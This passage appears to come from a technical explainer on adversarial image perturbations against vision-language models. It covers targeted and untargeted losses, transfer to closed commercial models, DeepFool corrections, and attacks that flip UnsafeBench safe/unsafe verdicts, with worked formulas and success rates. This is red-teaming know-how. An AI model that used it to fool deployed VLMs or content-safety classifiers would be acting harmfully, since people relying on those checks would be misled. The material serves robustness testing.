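| Loss | Gradient runs through | What the attacker controls | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity scores | the image encoder | which of the listed descriptions wins | anything outside the list |
| Encoder output | the image encoder | what the picture resembles to the language model | the wording, and the answer to a particular question |
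| Reply probability | the whole VLM | the reply to one question, word for word | replies to other questions |

To make a VLM deny that a photograph shows a dog, an attacker could move the encoder's output towards that of an empty garden. If this succeeds, the model should answer "No", but its answers about the rest of the picture, such as the weather, should change too. Pushing the output away from the original, with no target, may turn the dog into two dogs, and "Yes" would still be the natural reply. The attacker can instead raise the probability of "No" directly. The perturbation then depends on the question, and rewording the question may or may not undo it. Wang and colleagues give examples, with a budget of 16/255, in which the attack still works after rewording. One altered image made LLaVA name Vint Cerf both as the inventor of the World Wide Web and as the person known as its father.

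The encoder loss has a practical advantage when several VLMs share an encoder. Zini and colleagues note that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL uses the same encoder as the small version they attacked. An image computed on that encoder would give both language models the same altered vectors if the preprocessing matched, though the wording of their replies might still differ.

### When the gradients are hidden

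An outside attacker can't get pixel gradients from a VLM that a company offers only as an online service. One alternative is to learn from the model's replies. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) blank out one region of the image at a time to find which regions affect the reply most, then try random changes in those regions. Such searches are slow without gradients. Chen and colleagues attacked LVR, a relative of Qwen2.5-VL, with a gradient-free search that used the model's answer probabilities. After 300 queries, LVR's accuracy on MMVP had fallen from 70.7% to 49.3%, while PGD with gradients reduced it to 3.3%.

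The other option is to compute the image on open models and hope that it also fools the closed one, which researchers call transfer. This sometimes works because many VLMs use encoders of similar design, often CLIP or its descendants, trained on similar pictures. A perturbation is more likely to transfer if it relies on features common to several encoders rather than the peculiarities of one network. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports weaker direct transfer to commercial models because they differ more from the open ones, so it combines several open models and varies the input while computing the image. VMA's perturbations transfer poorly between architectures because they depend on one model's exact token probabilities.

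Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the most recent large measurement in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They used a targeted encoder loss on five open models at once, matching parts of the picture as well as the whole, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. In August 2026 they showed 1,000 altered images to each of five commercial VLMs and asked for short descriptions. GPT-4o compared each description with the same VLM's description of the target image, and a similarity score of at least 0.5 counted as success. They also tested an earlier method, MPCAttack, under the same conditions.

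| Model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

An attack counts as a success here if the model names roughly the subject the attacker chose, a much looser standard than VMA's exact sentences. The budget is also 16/255, four times what was enough with full access. Still, closed weights do not prevent such attacks, and the gap between the two columns shows how much the measured success rate depends on the method.

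Claims of transfer do not always hold up. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 400 million images to generate perturbations, and wrote that the resulting images transferred "seamlessly" to commercial systems from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. When Jia and colleagues retested the method, it succeeded on 0.6% of images against six newer commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and on 1.2% against six open models. The retest used different models and a stricter numerical rule, and Jia and colleagues had developed a competing method, but the drop is so large that the original claim can't be used to judge how well the attack works on current systems.

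Some newer models are harder to fool than their predecessors, and others are easier. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models, in a test that altered the accompanying text as well as the image. In tests by Jia and colleagues, the attack success rate rose slightly from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on 3.7 Flash, but it was 69.6% on GPT-5.5 and lower on all three of its successors.

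Perturbations of this size also usually work after the image is compressed or its colours are coarsely rounded. On 100 image pairs, the average success rate against the six earlier commercial models was 85.5%. It fell to 80.3% after JPEG compression and to 77.8% when each colour channel was reduced to 16 brightness levels, far fewer than in an ordinary image file. The 85.5% probably overestimates transfer, because Jia and colleagues chose several of the attack's settings by their success against those same six models on 100 pairs. On the full 1,000 pairs, the average was 75.0%. Against the five models of August 2026, which were not used to choose the settings, it was 66.7%.

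## Why an untargeted attack can drift into unrelated answers

An untargeted attack on a VLM makes the original reply less probable without specifying what the model should write instead. If only two answers are possible, making one less probable makes the other more probable. But a model that writes free text can replace "yes" with thousands of other replies, few of which mean "no".

### Two classes, one direction

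The slopes of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits show why untargeted and targeted attacks coincide in a two-way decision and why they part when there are more answers. If $L(A)$ is the loss for class $A$, then

$$\frac{\partial L(A)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - [j = A]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if $j$ is $A$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a classifier has only the classes $A$ and $B$ and labels an image $A$. An untargeted attack raises the loss for $A$, and a targeted attack lowers the loss for $B$. Since $p_A + p_B = 1$, they push the logits $(z_A, z_B)$ in these directions:

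$$\nabla_z L(A) = p_B\,(-1,\ 1) \qquad\qquad -\nabla_z L(B) = p_A\,(-1,\ 1)$$

Both attacks push $A$ down and $B$ up by equal amounts, so their sign steps on the pixels are identical.

The exception is a model so confident that the computer rounds $p_B$ to zero. This rounding stops the untargeted attack, but the targeted attack still works because $p_A$ is almost exactly 1.

### A whole vocabulary

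A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The formula for the slope stays the same, but raising the loss for the original token and lowering the loss for a target token are now different directions. The first pushes up every other token in proportion to its current probability, while the second pushes up only the target and pushes down all the others.

Suppose a user shows a VLM a photograph of a dog and asks, "Is there a dog? Answer yes or no." To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only four tokens can begin the reply: "yes" with a probability of 0.90, "The" with 0.06, "There" with 0.03 and "no" with 0.01. The two attacks push the logits as follows:

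| Token | Probability | Untargeted push | Push towards "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| The | 0.06 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| There | 0.03 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| no | 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.99 |

The untargeted attack pushes "The" up six times as hard as "no". With two classes the directions would coincide, but here they are about 54 degrees apart. If each attack takes two steps, each changing the logits by a Euclidean length of 2.42, the probabilities become:

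| Token | Untargeted, step 1 | Untargeted, step 2 | Targeted, step 1 | Targeted, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| There | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| no | 0.03 | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

"The" started with a small lead over "no", and the lead compounded. By the second step, the untargeted attack was pushing "The" up 16 times as hard as "no", and the probability of "no" fell back almost to where it began. The untargeted attack still did better on the loss it maximizes, raising the loss for "yes" from 0.11 to 3.96, while the targeted attack raised it only to 2.44.

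Real attacks change pixels, and each pixel change affects all the logits at once. In the pixel gradient, each wrong token contributes its probability times the slope of the difference between its logit and that of "yes". If that slope is ten times as large for "no" as for "The", "no" contributes $0.01 \times 10 = 0.10$, compared with 0.06 for "The", and the untargeted attack may produce "no". This could happen if small changes to the photograph easily hide the dog. The example therefore shows a bias in the loss, but experiments are needed to measure how often that bias determines the reply.

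The equivalence holds again if the attack and the scoring both compare only the logits of "yes" and "no". But if a user lets the attacked model write freely, its reply may still begin with "The".

### How the loss can rise while the meaning stays

A reply that begins with "The" may continue "The photo shows a dog on a lawn." This still answers the question with a yes. The loss depends on the probability of one particular wording, whereas the probability of a meaning is a sum over all the wordings that express it:

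$$P(\text{dog} \mid x, q) = \sum_{r \in R} P(r \mid x, q)$$

Here $R$ is the set of replies that say the image contains a dog. If $R$ consists of exactly the replies that begin with "yes" or "The", the probability of an affirmative answer falls only from 0.96 to 0.90 after two untargeted steps, even though the loss for "yes" grows more than thirtyfold.

Longer replies give the attack more ways to raise the loss without changing the answer. Suppose the original reply is "Yes, there is a brown dog", with a probability of 0.99 for "Yes" and 0.60 for "brown". The loss is summed over the tokens, and its gradient with respect to each original token's logit is the token's probability minus 1, which gives −0.01 for "Yes" and −0.40 for "brown". The gradient is therefore forty times as large for "brown" at the start of the attack, and the final reply may be "Yes, there is a black dog". Models are often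 less certain of such details than of the main point, so an untargeted attack tends to change the details first.

A high loss doesn't guarantee that the first word has changed. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the original token can remain the most probable one at any loss up to about 10.4, whereas the limit in a two-way decision is 0.69.

### What can replace the original answer

Replies to the dog question after an attack fall into five groups:

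| Outcome | Example | Original answer gone? | Opposite answer given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, reworded | "The photo shows a dog on a lawn." | no | no |
| Description without a verdict | "A sunny garden with a wooden fence." | yes | no |
| Irrelevant or broken text | "Window window window" | yes | no |
| Refusal | "I can't answer questions about this image." | yes | no |
| True reversal | "No." | yes | yes |

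Published definitions of an untargeted attack differ on what counts as success. Dai and colleagues require only that the answer be incorrect, so it is unclear whether a refusal or a bare description would count. Zini and colleagues define the goal as disrupting the model's interpretation of the image, which broken text would satisfy as well as a reversed answer.

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers, including some VLMs, that sort images into safe and unsafe. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to sort the VLMs' replies into "safe", "unsafe" and "uncertain". On unaltered images, only about 0.1% of the results were uncertain. InstructBLIP, for example, sometimes described a picture without judging it. The team warned that pushing a VLM away from "the image is safe" could produce text unrelated to the task, so they aimed their attacks at the opposite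 class. They did not report how often untargeted attacks drift.

Their answer reader also shows how a scoring rule can hide drift. It classified refusals as "unsafe", on the grounds that the image had triggered the model's own safeguards. If an attack turned a "safe" verdict into a refusal, this rule would count the change as a true reversal, even though the model had given no verdict.

### Drift in practice

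Captions give the clearest published examples of drift. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked OpenFlamingo, an open VLM with 9 billion parameters. For each photograph, they took one human-written caption and ran 500 steps of APGD to lower its probability. They printed eight results for each of two perturbation budgets and say they did not hand-pick them.

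With a budget of 1/255, most of the new captions were fluent sentences about something else. The model described horses grazing in a field as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket, and a plane taking off as the actor Abe Vigoda watching the Super Bowl. With a budget of 4/255, some captions were incoherent. For a group of giraffes in a zoo, the model wrote "spider web" over and over.

Schlarmann and Hein measured the attack's effect with CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption's wording matches captions people wrote for the same picture. On 1,000 photographs from the COCO collection, the score fell from 84.01 to 9.59 at the smaller budget and 1.69 at the larger one, 4/255. Human captions shuffled at random among the photographs scored 3.01 on average, so at 4/255 the attacked model's captions matched their pictures no better than captions written for other pictures.

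A caption has no opposite, so these results can't show how often an attack on a yes-or-no question reverses the answer. Schlarmann and Hein also attacked question answering. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, their attack cut accuracy from 34.72% to 1.92% at a budget of 1/255, but they did not categorize the wrong answers.

The closest available count of failure types comes from attacks on text-only models, which reword the question instead of changing pixels. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) sorts the failures these attacks caused into abstaining, making up content, misreading the context, reasoning badly and not doing the task. A failure could belong to more than one group. Abstention was the most common failure for attacks run on local models, several of which had used "Unable to answer" as their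 target. Reasoning errors were the most common when the model was reached through an online service. These proportions can't be applied to attacks on images, but they show that the choice of target text strongly affects which kind of failure an experiment finds.

### An untargeted test of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

In December 2025, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, reported an untargeted PGD attack on two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Their stated aim was to make the replies worse in quality, relevance or correctness, with no particular wrong answer in mind. They drew 500 questions from VQA v2, a large collection of questions about photographs with answers from several people, and left the questions unchanged while perturbing the photographs. L-infinity budgets ranged from 2/255 to 255/255, and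 the number of steps from 5 to 30. These are the shares of all 500 questions that each model answered correctly:

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

At 4/255, Llama's accuracy was 10.4 points below its baseline, its largest drop at any budget. The 255/255 run used a new sample of questions, on which Llama scored 41.6% without an attack. Fox and colleagues also read individual replies and found incorrect, irrelevant and nonsensical answers, especially at the larger budgets. They don't report how many replies were of each kind, so the 7-point drop for LLaVA at 2/255 could be mostly reversals or mostly nonsense.

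Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision was more robust than LLaVA because its accuracy fell by fewer points under strong attacks. The ranking changes at some budgets if the drop is measured as a share of each model's original accuracy. At 8/255, Llama lost 9.8 points, or 23% of its original accuracy, while LLaVA lost 8.4 points, or about 10%. By this measure, LLaVA was more robust at 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and Llama only at the two largest budgets. Llama's original accuracy is also questionable because it was well below the 75.2% that Meta reported on the full VQA v2 dataset. Fox and colleagues suspect that their own prompts or image processing caused most of the difference.

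The bigger doubt is whether the attack was strong enough. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the photograph with any image, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Some questions are easy to guess without a picture, but results from a much stronger attack suggest that guessing explains little of that accuracy. *Robust CLIP* (2024) reports that the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 74.5% on VQA v2 to 2.9% at a budget of 2/255, and to 0.0% at 4/255. The attack was again tested on 500 images.

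Several differences could account for the gap:

- At 2/255, Fox and colleagues took five steps of half a grey level. *Robust CLIP* used runs of 100 steps and repeated them against several answers.
- They ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic throughout. The stronger attack began in 16 bits and switched to 32 for the questions that were hardest to break.
- Their formula for the loss includes the image and the question but no answer. If their program scored the words of the question, the attack would have made the question less probable and only disturbed the answer by accident.
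- They accepted a reply if it matched any one of the human answers, or if either text contained the other. Under that rule, a stray remark about snow counts as a correct "no", because "snow" contains those two letters.

Llama's results also suggest that the search was weak. Its accuracy was 32.4% at 4/255 but 37.4% at 128/255, whereas true robust accuracy on the same questions can't rise with the perturbation budget. The study does show that an untargeted attack can reduce both models' accuracy, but the size of the drops is weak evidence of how robust the models are.

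### Attacking several correct answers

The stronger attack also accounts for rewording. If people answered a question with "sofa" and "couch", an attack that only makes "sofa" less likely may leave the model answering "couch", which is still correct. For visual questions, *Robust CLIP* attacks the five most common of the ten human answers, one after another, and stops once the model's score for the question reaches zero. If that fails, it tries to make the model reply "Maybe" and then "Word".

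Those last two steps are targeted attacks used for an untargeted goal. They optimise towards a fixed target output, and almost any target will do when the only aim is a wrong answer. The 0.0% accuracy at 4/255 therefore doesn't measure how often "yes" became "no", because a model that replied "Word" to every question would get the same score.

The same work compares this combination with the earlier attack by Schlarmann and Hein, which used a single correct answer. Both attacked OpenFlamingo on 200 VQA v2 questions with a budget of 4/255:

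| Image encoder | One answer | Several answers and targets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| CLIP trained to resist attacks | 29.8% | 21.4% |

On the more resistant encoder, robust accuracy measured with the single-answer attack was at least 8.4 percentage points too high. That attack also took over five hours on average, compared with 40 minutes for the combination. The two attacks differ in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from covering more wordings.

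### When an untargeted attack is the right tool

Many tasks have no opposite answer. A caption can be wrong in many ways, and so can the answer to "What colour is the bus?" If a blind person relies on a VLM to describe a street, any wrong description may be dangerous, and a tester wants to know how often an attacker could cause one. An untargeted attack can measure this, as long as it covers the common correct wordings and the scoring recognises correct answers that are worded differently. Researchers also use images from untargeted attacks to train more resistant models.

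An untargeted attack is also usually quicker than a targeted one. In a test on 100 COCO photographs at a budget of 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein found that ten untargeted steps lowered the CIDEr score to 38.57, compared with 73.88 after one step. A targeted attack that had to produce an exact sentence succeeded on none of the photographs after ten steps, on 12% after 100 and on 83% after 5,000. A one-word target such as "no" is much easier to produce than a whole sentence, so the difference in speed should be smaller for yes-or-no questions.

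When someone acts on a model's answer, different kinds of failure have different consequences. Suppose a factory uses a VLM to check photographs of welds for cracks. If the model replies with a string of repeated words, the operator can see that something is wrong and look at the weld, but the operator would have no such warning from a false "no". The success rate of an untargeted attack counts both failures, so a tester who wants to know how often a cracked weld would pass inspection has to count the false "no" answers separately.

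## Aiming the attack at the opposite class

A tester who wants to know how often an altered image reverses a VLM's verdict can set the opposite verdict as the target and raise its probability. Qu and colleagues did this with models that rate images as safe or unsafe. Their attack starts from an image that the model has rated correctly and solves

$$\min_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, r_o) \qquad \text{subject to } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon$$

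where $r_o$ is the text of the opposite verdict. If the model called the image safe, the target text is "unsafe".

The attack uses the pixel gradient of this loss to update the image. RoBERTa then classifies the model's reply to the altered image. The attack stops when RoBERTa assigns the opposite class, so a vague reply does not end the search. The budget is 0.01, and PGD and DeepFool can take up to 100 steps, while FGSM takes one. Qu and colleagues set the same limits for five ordinary image classifiers to compare them with the two VLMs they attacked, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They left out GPT-4V because its gradients are not available.

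The loss targets one exact wording, but the attack stops at any reply that RoBERTa classifies as the opposite class, so the result depends on RoBERTa's accuracy. In the published version of the paper, Qu (2025) reports that RoBERTa classified 99.2% of 600 sampled replies correctly. That sample included replies from GPT-4V, which the study did not attack, so the figure may not hold for the odd replies that altered images can produce. RoBERTa also classifies up to 100 replies in a 100-step run, and a single error can end the attack. If each classification had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, 55% of full-length runs would contain at least one error. The share of runs that an error stops should be much lower, because successive replies are often identical and only errors towards the opposite class stop the attack. A second reader could check the final replies for these errors.

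Researchers aimed attacks at opposite labels before VLMs wrote free text. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers that sort memes into hateful and non-hateful. They ran PGD on each meme's picture, leaving the text unchanged, to minimise the cross-entropy loss for the opposite of the correct label. Where gradients could pass through the whole model, the attack flipped the labels of 98% of the memes the model had classified correctly. Random noise of the same size flipped 5% to 8%. Their perturbation budget was 0.1, ten times that of Qu and colleagues if both used the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

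These classifiers had only two possible outputs, so an untargeted attack would have moved the pixels in the same direction as an attack aimed at the opposite of the correct label. But the meme classifiers were right only 59% to 63% of the time. When a classifier had already mislabelled a meme, the attack's target was the wrong label it had given, and the perturbation could only increase its confidence in that label. Both studies avoid counting such cases as successes by scoring only images that the model originally classified correctly.

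### Rewriting the three methods

FGSM and PGD each need two changes, a new text in the loss and a minus sign in the step. With $r_y$ for the original reply, the two versions are:

| Method | Away from the original reply | Towards the opposite reply |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, r_y))$ | $\delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, r_o))$ |
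| PGD | $x^{t+1} = \Pi(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, r_y)))$ | $x^{t+1} = \Pi(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, r_o)))$ |

Changing only the text or only the sign defeats the attack. Using the new text with the old plus sign makes the opposite verdict less likely at each step, while using the old text with the new minus sign reinforces the original reply. This mistake is easy to make when working from the paper by Qu and colleagues, because its appendix gives only the untargeted forms of FGSM and PGD.

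DeepFool takes more work because a VLM has no ready-made score whose sign gives the verdict. The natural candidate is the log-probability of the original reply minus that of the target:

$$f(x) = \log P(r_y \mid x, q) - \log P(r_o \mid x, q)$$

The score is positive when the original reply is the more probable of the two. If each reply is a single token, the softmax denominators cancel and $f$ is the difference between two logits, as in a classifier. In the dog example, "yes" had a probability of 0.90 and "no" had 0.01, so $f = \log 90 \approx 4.5$. The denominators also cancel for "The image is safe" and "The image is unsafe", because the opening words have the same probability in both sentences and only the last word affects the score.

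A score of zero means that the two chosen replies are equally likely, but a third reply may be likelier than either. If "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.10 and "The" has 0.80, $f$ is zero and the model's reply begins with "The". Running more DeepFool steps does not help, because once $f$ turns negative, the formula sends the image back to the tie. One remedy is to use a score that compares the opposite token with all its rivals:

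$$f(x) = \max_{j \neq o} z_j - z_o$$

This is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss without its floor at zero. It reaches zero only when the opposite token is about to become the model's most probable token.

Qu and colleagues do not say which function they used for the VLMs. The instructions published with their code list DeepFool as an option for both LLaVA and InstructBLIP but do not define the function either. Anyone repeating that part of the study has to check the attack scripts.

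### The printed DeepFool step

The appendix to the preprint by Qu and colleagues also gives a DeepFool step that differs from the original. The two formulas are

$$\text{UnsafeBench: } \frac{f}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert_\infty}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f) \qquad\qquad \text{DeepFool: } \frac{|f|}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f)$$

The original formula, from *DeepFool*, divides by the gradient's L1 norm, which is the dual of the L-infinity norm that limits the perturbation. The UnsafeBench version divides by the gradient's L-infinity norm, which is its largest absolute value. Neither formula has a minus sign. *DeepFool* does not need one here because it defines $f$ as the new class's score minus the original's, so a step along the gradient raises the new class's score relative to the original's. If $f$ is the original reply's score minus the target's, as above, the step needs a minus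 sign.

In the earlier linear example, with weights of (3, 4) and a score of 12, the correct step was 12/7. Dividing the score by the largest weight, 4, instead gives a step of 3, which lowers the score by 21 and overshoots to −9.

The error grows with the number of inputs. If an image has 150,528 values and the average absolute gradient is a tenth of the largest, the L1 norm is $150{,}528 \times 0.1 \approx 15{,}000$ times the L-infinity norm, and the printed step is 15,000 times too long. If the correct step would change each pixel value by 0.001, the printed step would change it by 15, on a scale from 0 to 1.

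Clipping to the budget of 0.01 would hide the problem. Nearly every pixel value would end up at the edge of the budget, as in FGSM, except those that reached black or full brightness first. At the next step, each value would stay put or jump to the opposite edge, depending on the sign of its gradient. A 100-step run would in effect be PGD with a step size large enough to cross the whole budget. That may be an effective attack, but it would no longer search for a small perturbation.

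The mistake may be only in the printed formula. Examining the perturbations could show whether it is, since the printed version would leave almost all changes at 0.01 in size, while the original would often produce smaller ones. This affects how to interpret the study's results, in which the attack labelled DeepFool was the strongest of the three on both VLMs.

### Choosing the target text

Two target texts with the same meaning can differ greatly in how hard they are to reach. Suppose a model almost always answers in full sentences that begin with "The". If the target is the single word "Unsafe", the attack has to change how the answer starts as well as the verdict. The sentence "The image is unsafe" is a better target for this model. If the model gives the first three words a probability of 0.99 each and "unsafe" a probability of 0.02, the slopes of the loss for those four tokens are 0.01,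 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 in size, so the attack works almost entirely on the word that decides the verdict. A tester can find suitable wording by showing the model unaltered images of the opposite class and copying its replies.

A target can also consist of only the first token of the reply. This suits yes-or-no questions and takes less computation, but it leaves the rest of the reply uncontrolled. A reply that begins with "No" may turn out to be "No doubt about it, that is a dog." A reply can also contain the intended keyword and still give the opposite verdict. For example, one of the sample replies that Qu and colleagues used to teach RoBERTa the "safe" class begins "the image is not considered unsafe". A whole-reply target avoids this if it includes the marker that ends the reply, so that the model stops before adding a qualification.

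Comparing whole replies also biases DeepFool's score against a target that is longer than the original, because every extra token multiplies the reply's probability by a number below 1. If the original is "Safe" and the target is a sentence of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, the target's log-probability is −2.2 even though every token is likely. Using two sentences that differ only in the verdict removes most of this bias.

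### Several prompts

The model's verdict can change with the wording of the prompt. Qu and colleagues asked about each image with three prompts and took the majority verdict. The first prompt asked for a rating of safe or unsafe, the second added definitions of unsafe content, and the third also told the model to set aside its own definition. GPT-4V's F1 score, which accounts for both missed unsafe images and false alarms, was 0.61 with the first prompt, 0.68 with the second and 0.71 with the third. In describing the attack, Qu and colleagues do not say whether they used one prompt or all three.

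To reverse a majority vote, one perturbation has to work with at least two of the three prompts. Minimizing the sum of the three losses can waste effort on a prompt whose vote the attack does not need. Suppose the target is a single token and its losses under the three prompts are 0.5, 0.9 and 6. The first prompt already produces the target, the second is close to producing it, and the third is far from it. The slopes of the losses with respect to the target's logit are 0.39, 0.59 and nearly 1 in size, so the sum pushes hardest on the third prompt. Reducing the second-lowest loss at each step would concentrate on the vote that decides the majority.

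### Leaving a margin

An attack that stops as soon as the verdict changes leaves the image close to the decision boundary. Saving the file, rewording the prompt or running the model on different hardware may then restore the original verdict. If the model samples tokens, it will also often give the original verdict when asked again, because the two verdicts are almost equally likely.

The tester can require the target to lead by a margin $\kappa$ (kappa), so that the attack continues until

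$$\log P(r_o \mid x, q) - \log P(r_y \mid x, q) \ge \kappa$$

A margin of 2.2 makes the target about nine times as probable as the original reply. Replacing $f$ with $f + \kappa$ adds the margin to DeepFool and keeps its steps from reversing where the two replies are equally probable. The margin requires a larger perturbation. In the dog example, where the score starts at 4.5, a margin of 2.2 would make the perturbation 49% larger on a linear model. Under a fixed budget, fewer attacks would succeed and the measured robust accuracy would be higher, so results with different margins are not directly comparable.

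### When there is no single opposite

With more than two classes, the tester has to decide which wrong answer to aim for. UnsafeBench sorts unsafe images into 11 categories, such as violence and spam, so a model that classified them by category could give ten wrong answers for each image. The factory model that checks welds might grade them "good", "repairable" or "reject". For a weld that should be rejected, "repairable" may be an easier target than "good", but "good" is the dangerous mistake.

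A tester who wants to know whether an attack can cause any wrong grade can follow DeepFool's rule and target the class with the smallest estimated distance. Trying each wrong class in turn, as the targeted version of APGD does with the nine most likely ones, is slower but depends less on the estimate. A tester who wants to know how often bad welds would pass inspection should always target "good", because the success rate for the easiest target is a poor measure of that risk.

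### The cost of a fixed wording

A targeted attack with one fixed text has a narrower goal than the tester does. Let $O$ be the set of all replies that express the opposite verdict. The attack raises the probability of one reply in $O$, while the tester cares about their total. Suppose an altered image gives these probabilities, and the target is "Unsafe":

| Reply | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|
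| "Unsafe" | unsafe | 0.05 |
| "The image is unsafe" | unsafe | 0.40 |
| "This picture is not safe" | unsafe | 0.25 |
| "The image is safe" | safe | 0.30 |

The model now favours the opposite verdict by 70% to 30%, but the loss for the target text is still 3.0. Minimising this loss pushes down every reply other than the target, in proportion to its probability. If each reply had its own logit, the next step would therefore push "The image is unsafe" down harder than "The image is safe", even though "The image is unsafe" gives the verdict the attack is meant to produce.

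Qu and colleagues' stopping rule reduces this problem, because RoBERTa would accept the reply "The image is unsafe" and the attack would end. But the rule only helps when the search happens to produce such a reply, since it does not change the direction of the earlier steps.

A loss over several wordings would change the direction as well. The tester lists common ways of giving the opposite verdict and minimises $-\log \sum_{r \in O} P(r \mid x, q)$ over the list. The gradient of this loss is a weighted average of the gradients for the separate texts:

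$$\sum_{r \in O} w_r \nabla_x L(\theta, x, r), \qquad w_r = \frac{P(r \mid x, q)}{\sum_{s \in O} P(s \mid x, q)}$$

In the example, "The image is unsafe" gets a weight of 0.57 and "Unsafe" only 0.07, so the attack mostly follows the wording the model is already more likely to produce. The weighting requires extra computation because the model has to score every text on the list at each step.

If an attack targets only one wording of the opposite verdict, its failure is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Another perturbation within the same budget might have made the model give that verdict in different words.

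### Keeping the other answers intact

A perturbation that reverses one answer may also change answers to unrelated questions about the picture. Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Replace-then-Perturb*, argue that a targeted attack on a VLM should change only the part of the scene the attacker chose. Their opening example is a picture of an apple among books, pencils and alphabet blocks, where the attack should make the model identify the apple as a baseball. If the model answers "a baseball" but can no longer say what lies below it, the attack has affected more than the chosen object, and follow-up questions could expose it.

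The method first makes an ordinary edited picture. One model finds the apple and masks it, and another paints a baseball into the gap. The attack then perturbs the original photograph so that the image encoder's output for each patch resembles its output for the edited picture. For the patches that show the books, the target is nearly the same as the original output, so matching it tends to preserve them. The comparison method moves a single summary vector for the whole image towards the vector for the word "baseball", with no information about where the baseball should be. In one printed example, where the target was a safety helmet, LLaVA's output under the comparison method also mentioned a person's head that was not visible in the picture.

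Evtimov and colleagues had used a similar idea with pictures made by hand. Their dataset paired 483 memes with counterparts that had the same text, a different picture and the opposite label. An attacker with access only to a classifier's public object detector could alter a meme's picture so that the detector's output resembled its output for the counterpart. This changed the label of 45% of the memes that the classifiers had originally labelled correctly. With this method, the attacker can aim at the opposite class without choosing any wording, but needs a suitable picture.

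To test whether an attack changes only the chosen object, Jang and colleagues wrote 1,001 questions about 100 photographs. The answers to 499 should change when the object does, and the answers to the other 502 should stay the same. They scored an attacked model's answer as correct if it was at least as similar to a reference answer for the edited picture as to one for the original. These are the scores by word overlap, with a majority vote over reference answers from five VLMs:

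| Target and search method | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, iterative FGSM | 43.5% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Edited picture, iterative FGSM | 38.3% | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Edited picture, Contrastive-Adv | 45.7% | 76.8% | 79.4% |

Contrastive-Adv, the paper's own search method, applies random rotations, flips and resizing during the attack and also pushes the encoder's output away from its output for the original photograph. It accounts for most of the improvement at a budget of 16/255. With iterative FGSM, the edited picture was a worse target than the word at the smallest budget and only slightly better at 16/255.

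The scoring rule also works poorly for the 502 questions whose answers should not change. If the two reference answers are identical, any reply, even broken text, is equally similar to both and counts as correct. The evidence that the attack leaves such answers unchanged therefore comes mainly from the printed examples.

A more direct test would record the model's original replies to a set of unrelated questions and count how many still have the same meaning after the attack. The attack itself can include the same requirement. If $q_1, \dots, q_K$ are the other questions and $r_1, \dots, r_K$ are the original replies, it can minimise

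$$L(\theta, x+\delta, q, r_o) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta, x+\delta, q_k, r_k)$$

where each loss now names its question and $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much the other answers matter. Each added question requires another pass through the model at every step, and the perturbation has to satisfy more conditions within the same budget. For a factory model that only ever answers one question about each weld, the extra terms would make the attack weaker without making the test more realistic. They matter when a person can question the model further before acting on its verdict.

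## What the measurements show and how far to trust them

### The UnsafeBench results

Qu and colleagues used their opposite-class attack to compare LLaVA and InstructBLIP with five ordinary image classifiers. Their benchmark, UnsafeBench, contains about 10,000 images, each labeled safe or unsafe. The real photographs come from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images from the web. The AI-generated pictures come from Lexica, an online gallery of images made mostly with Stable Diffusion.

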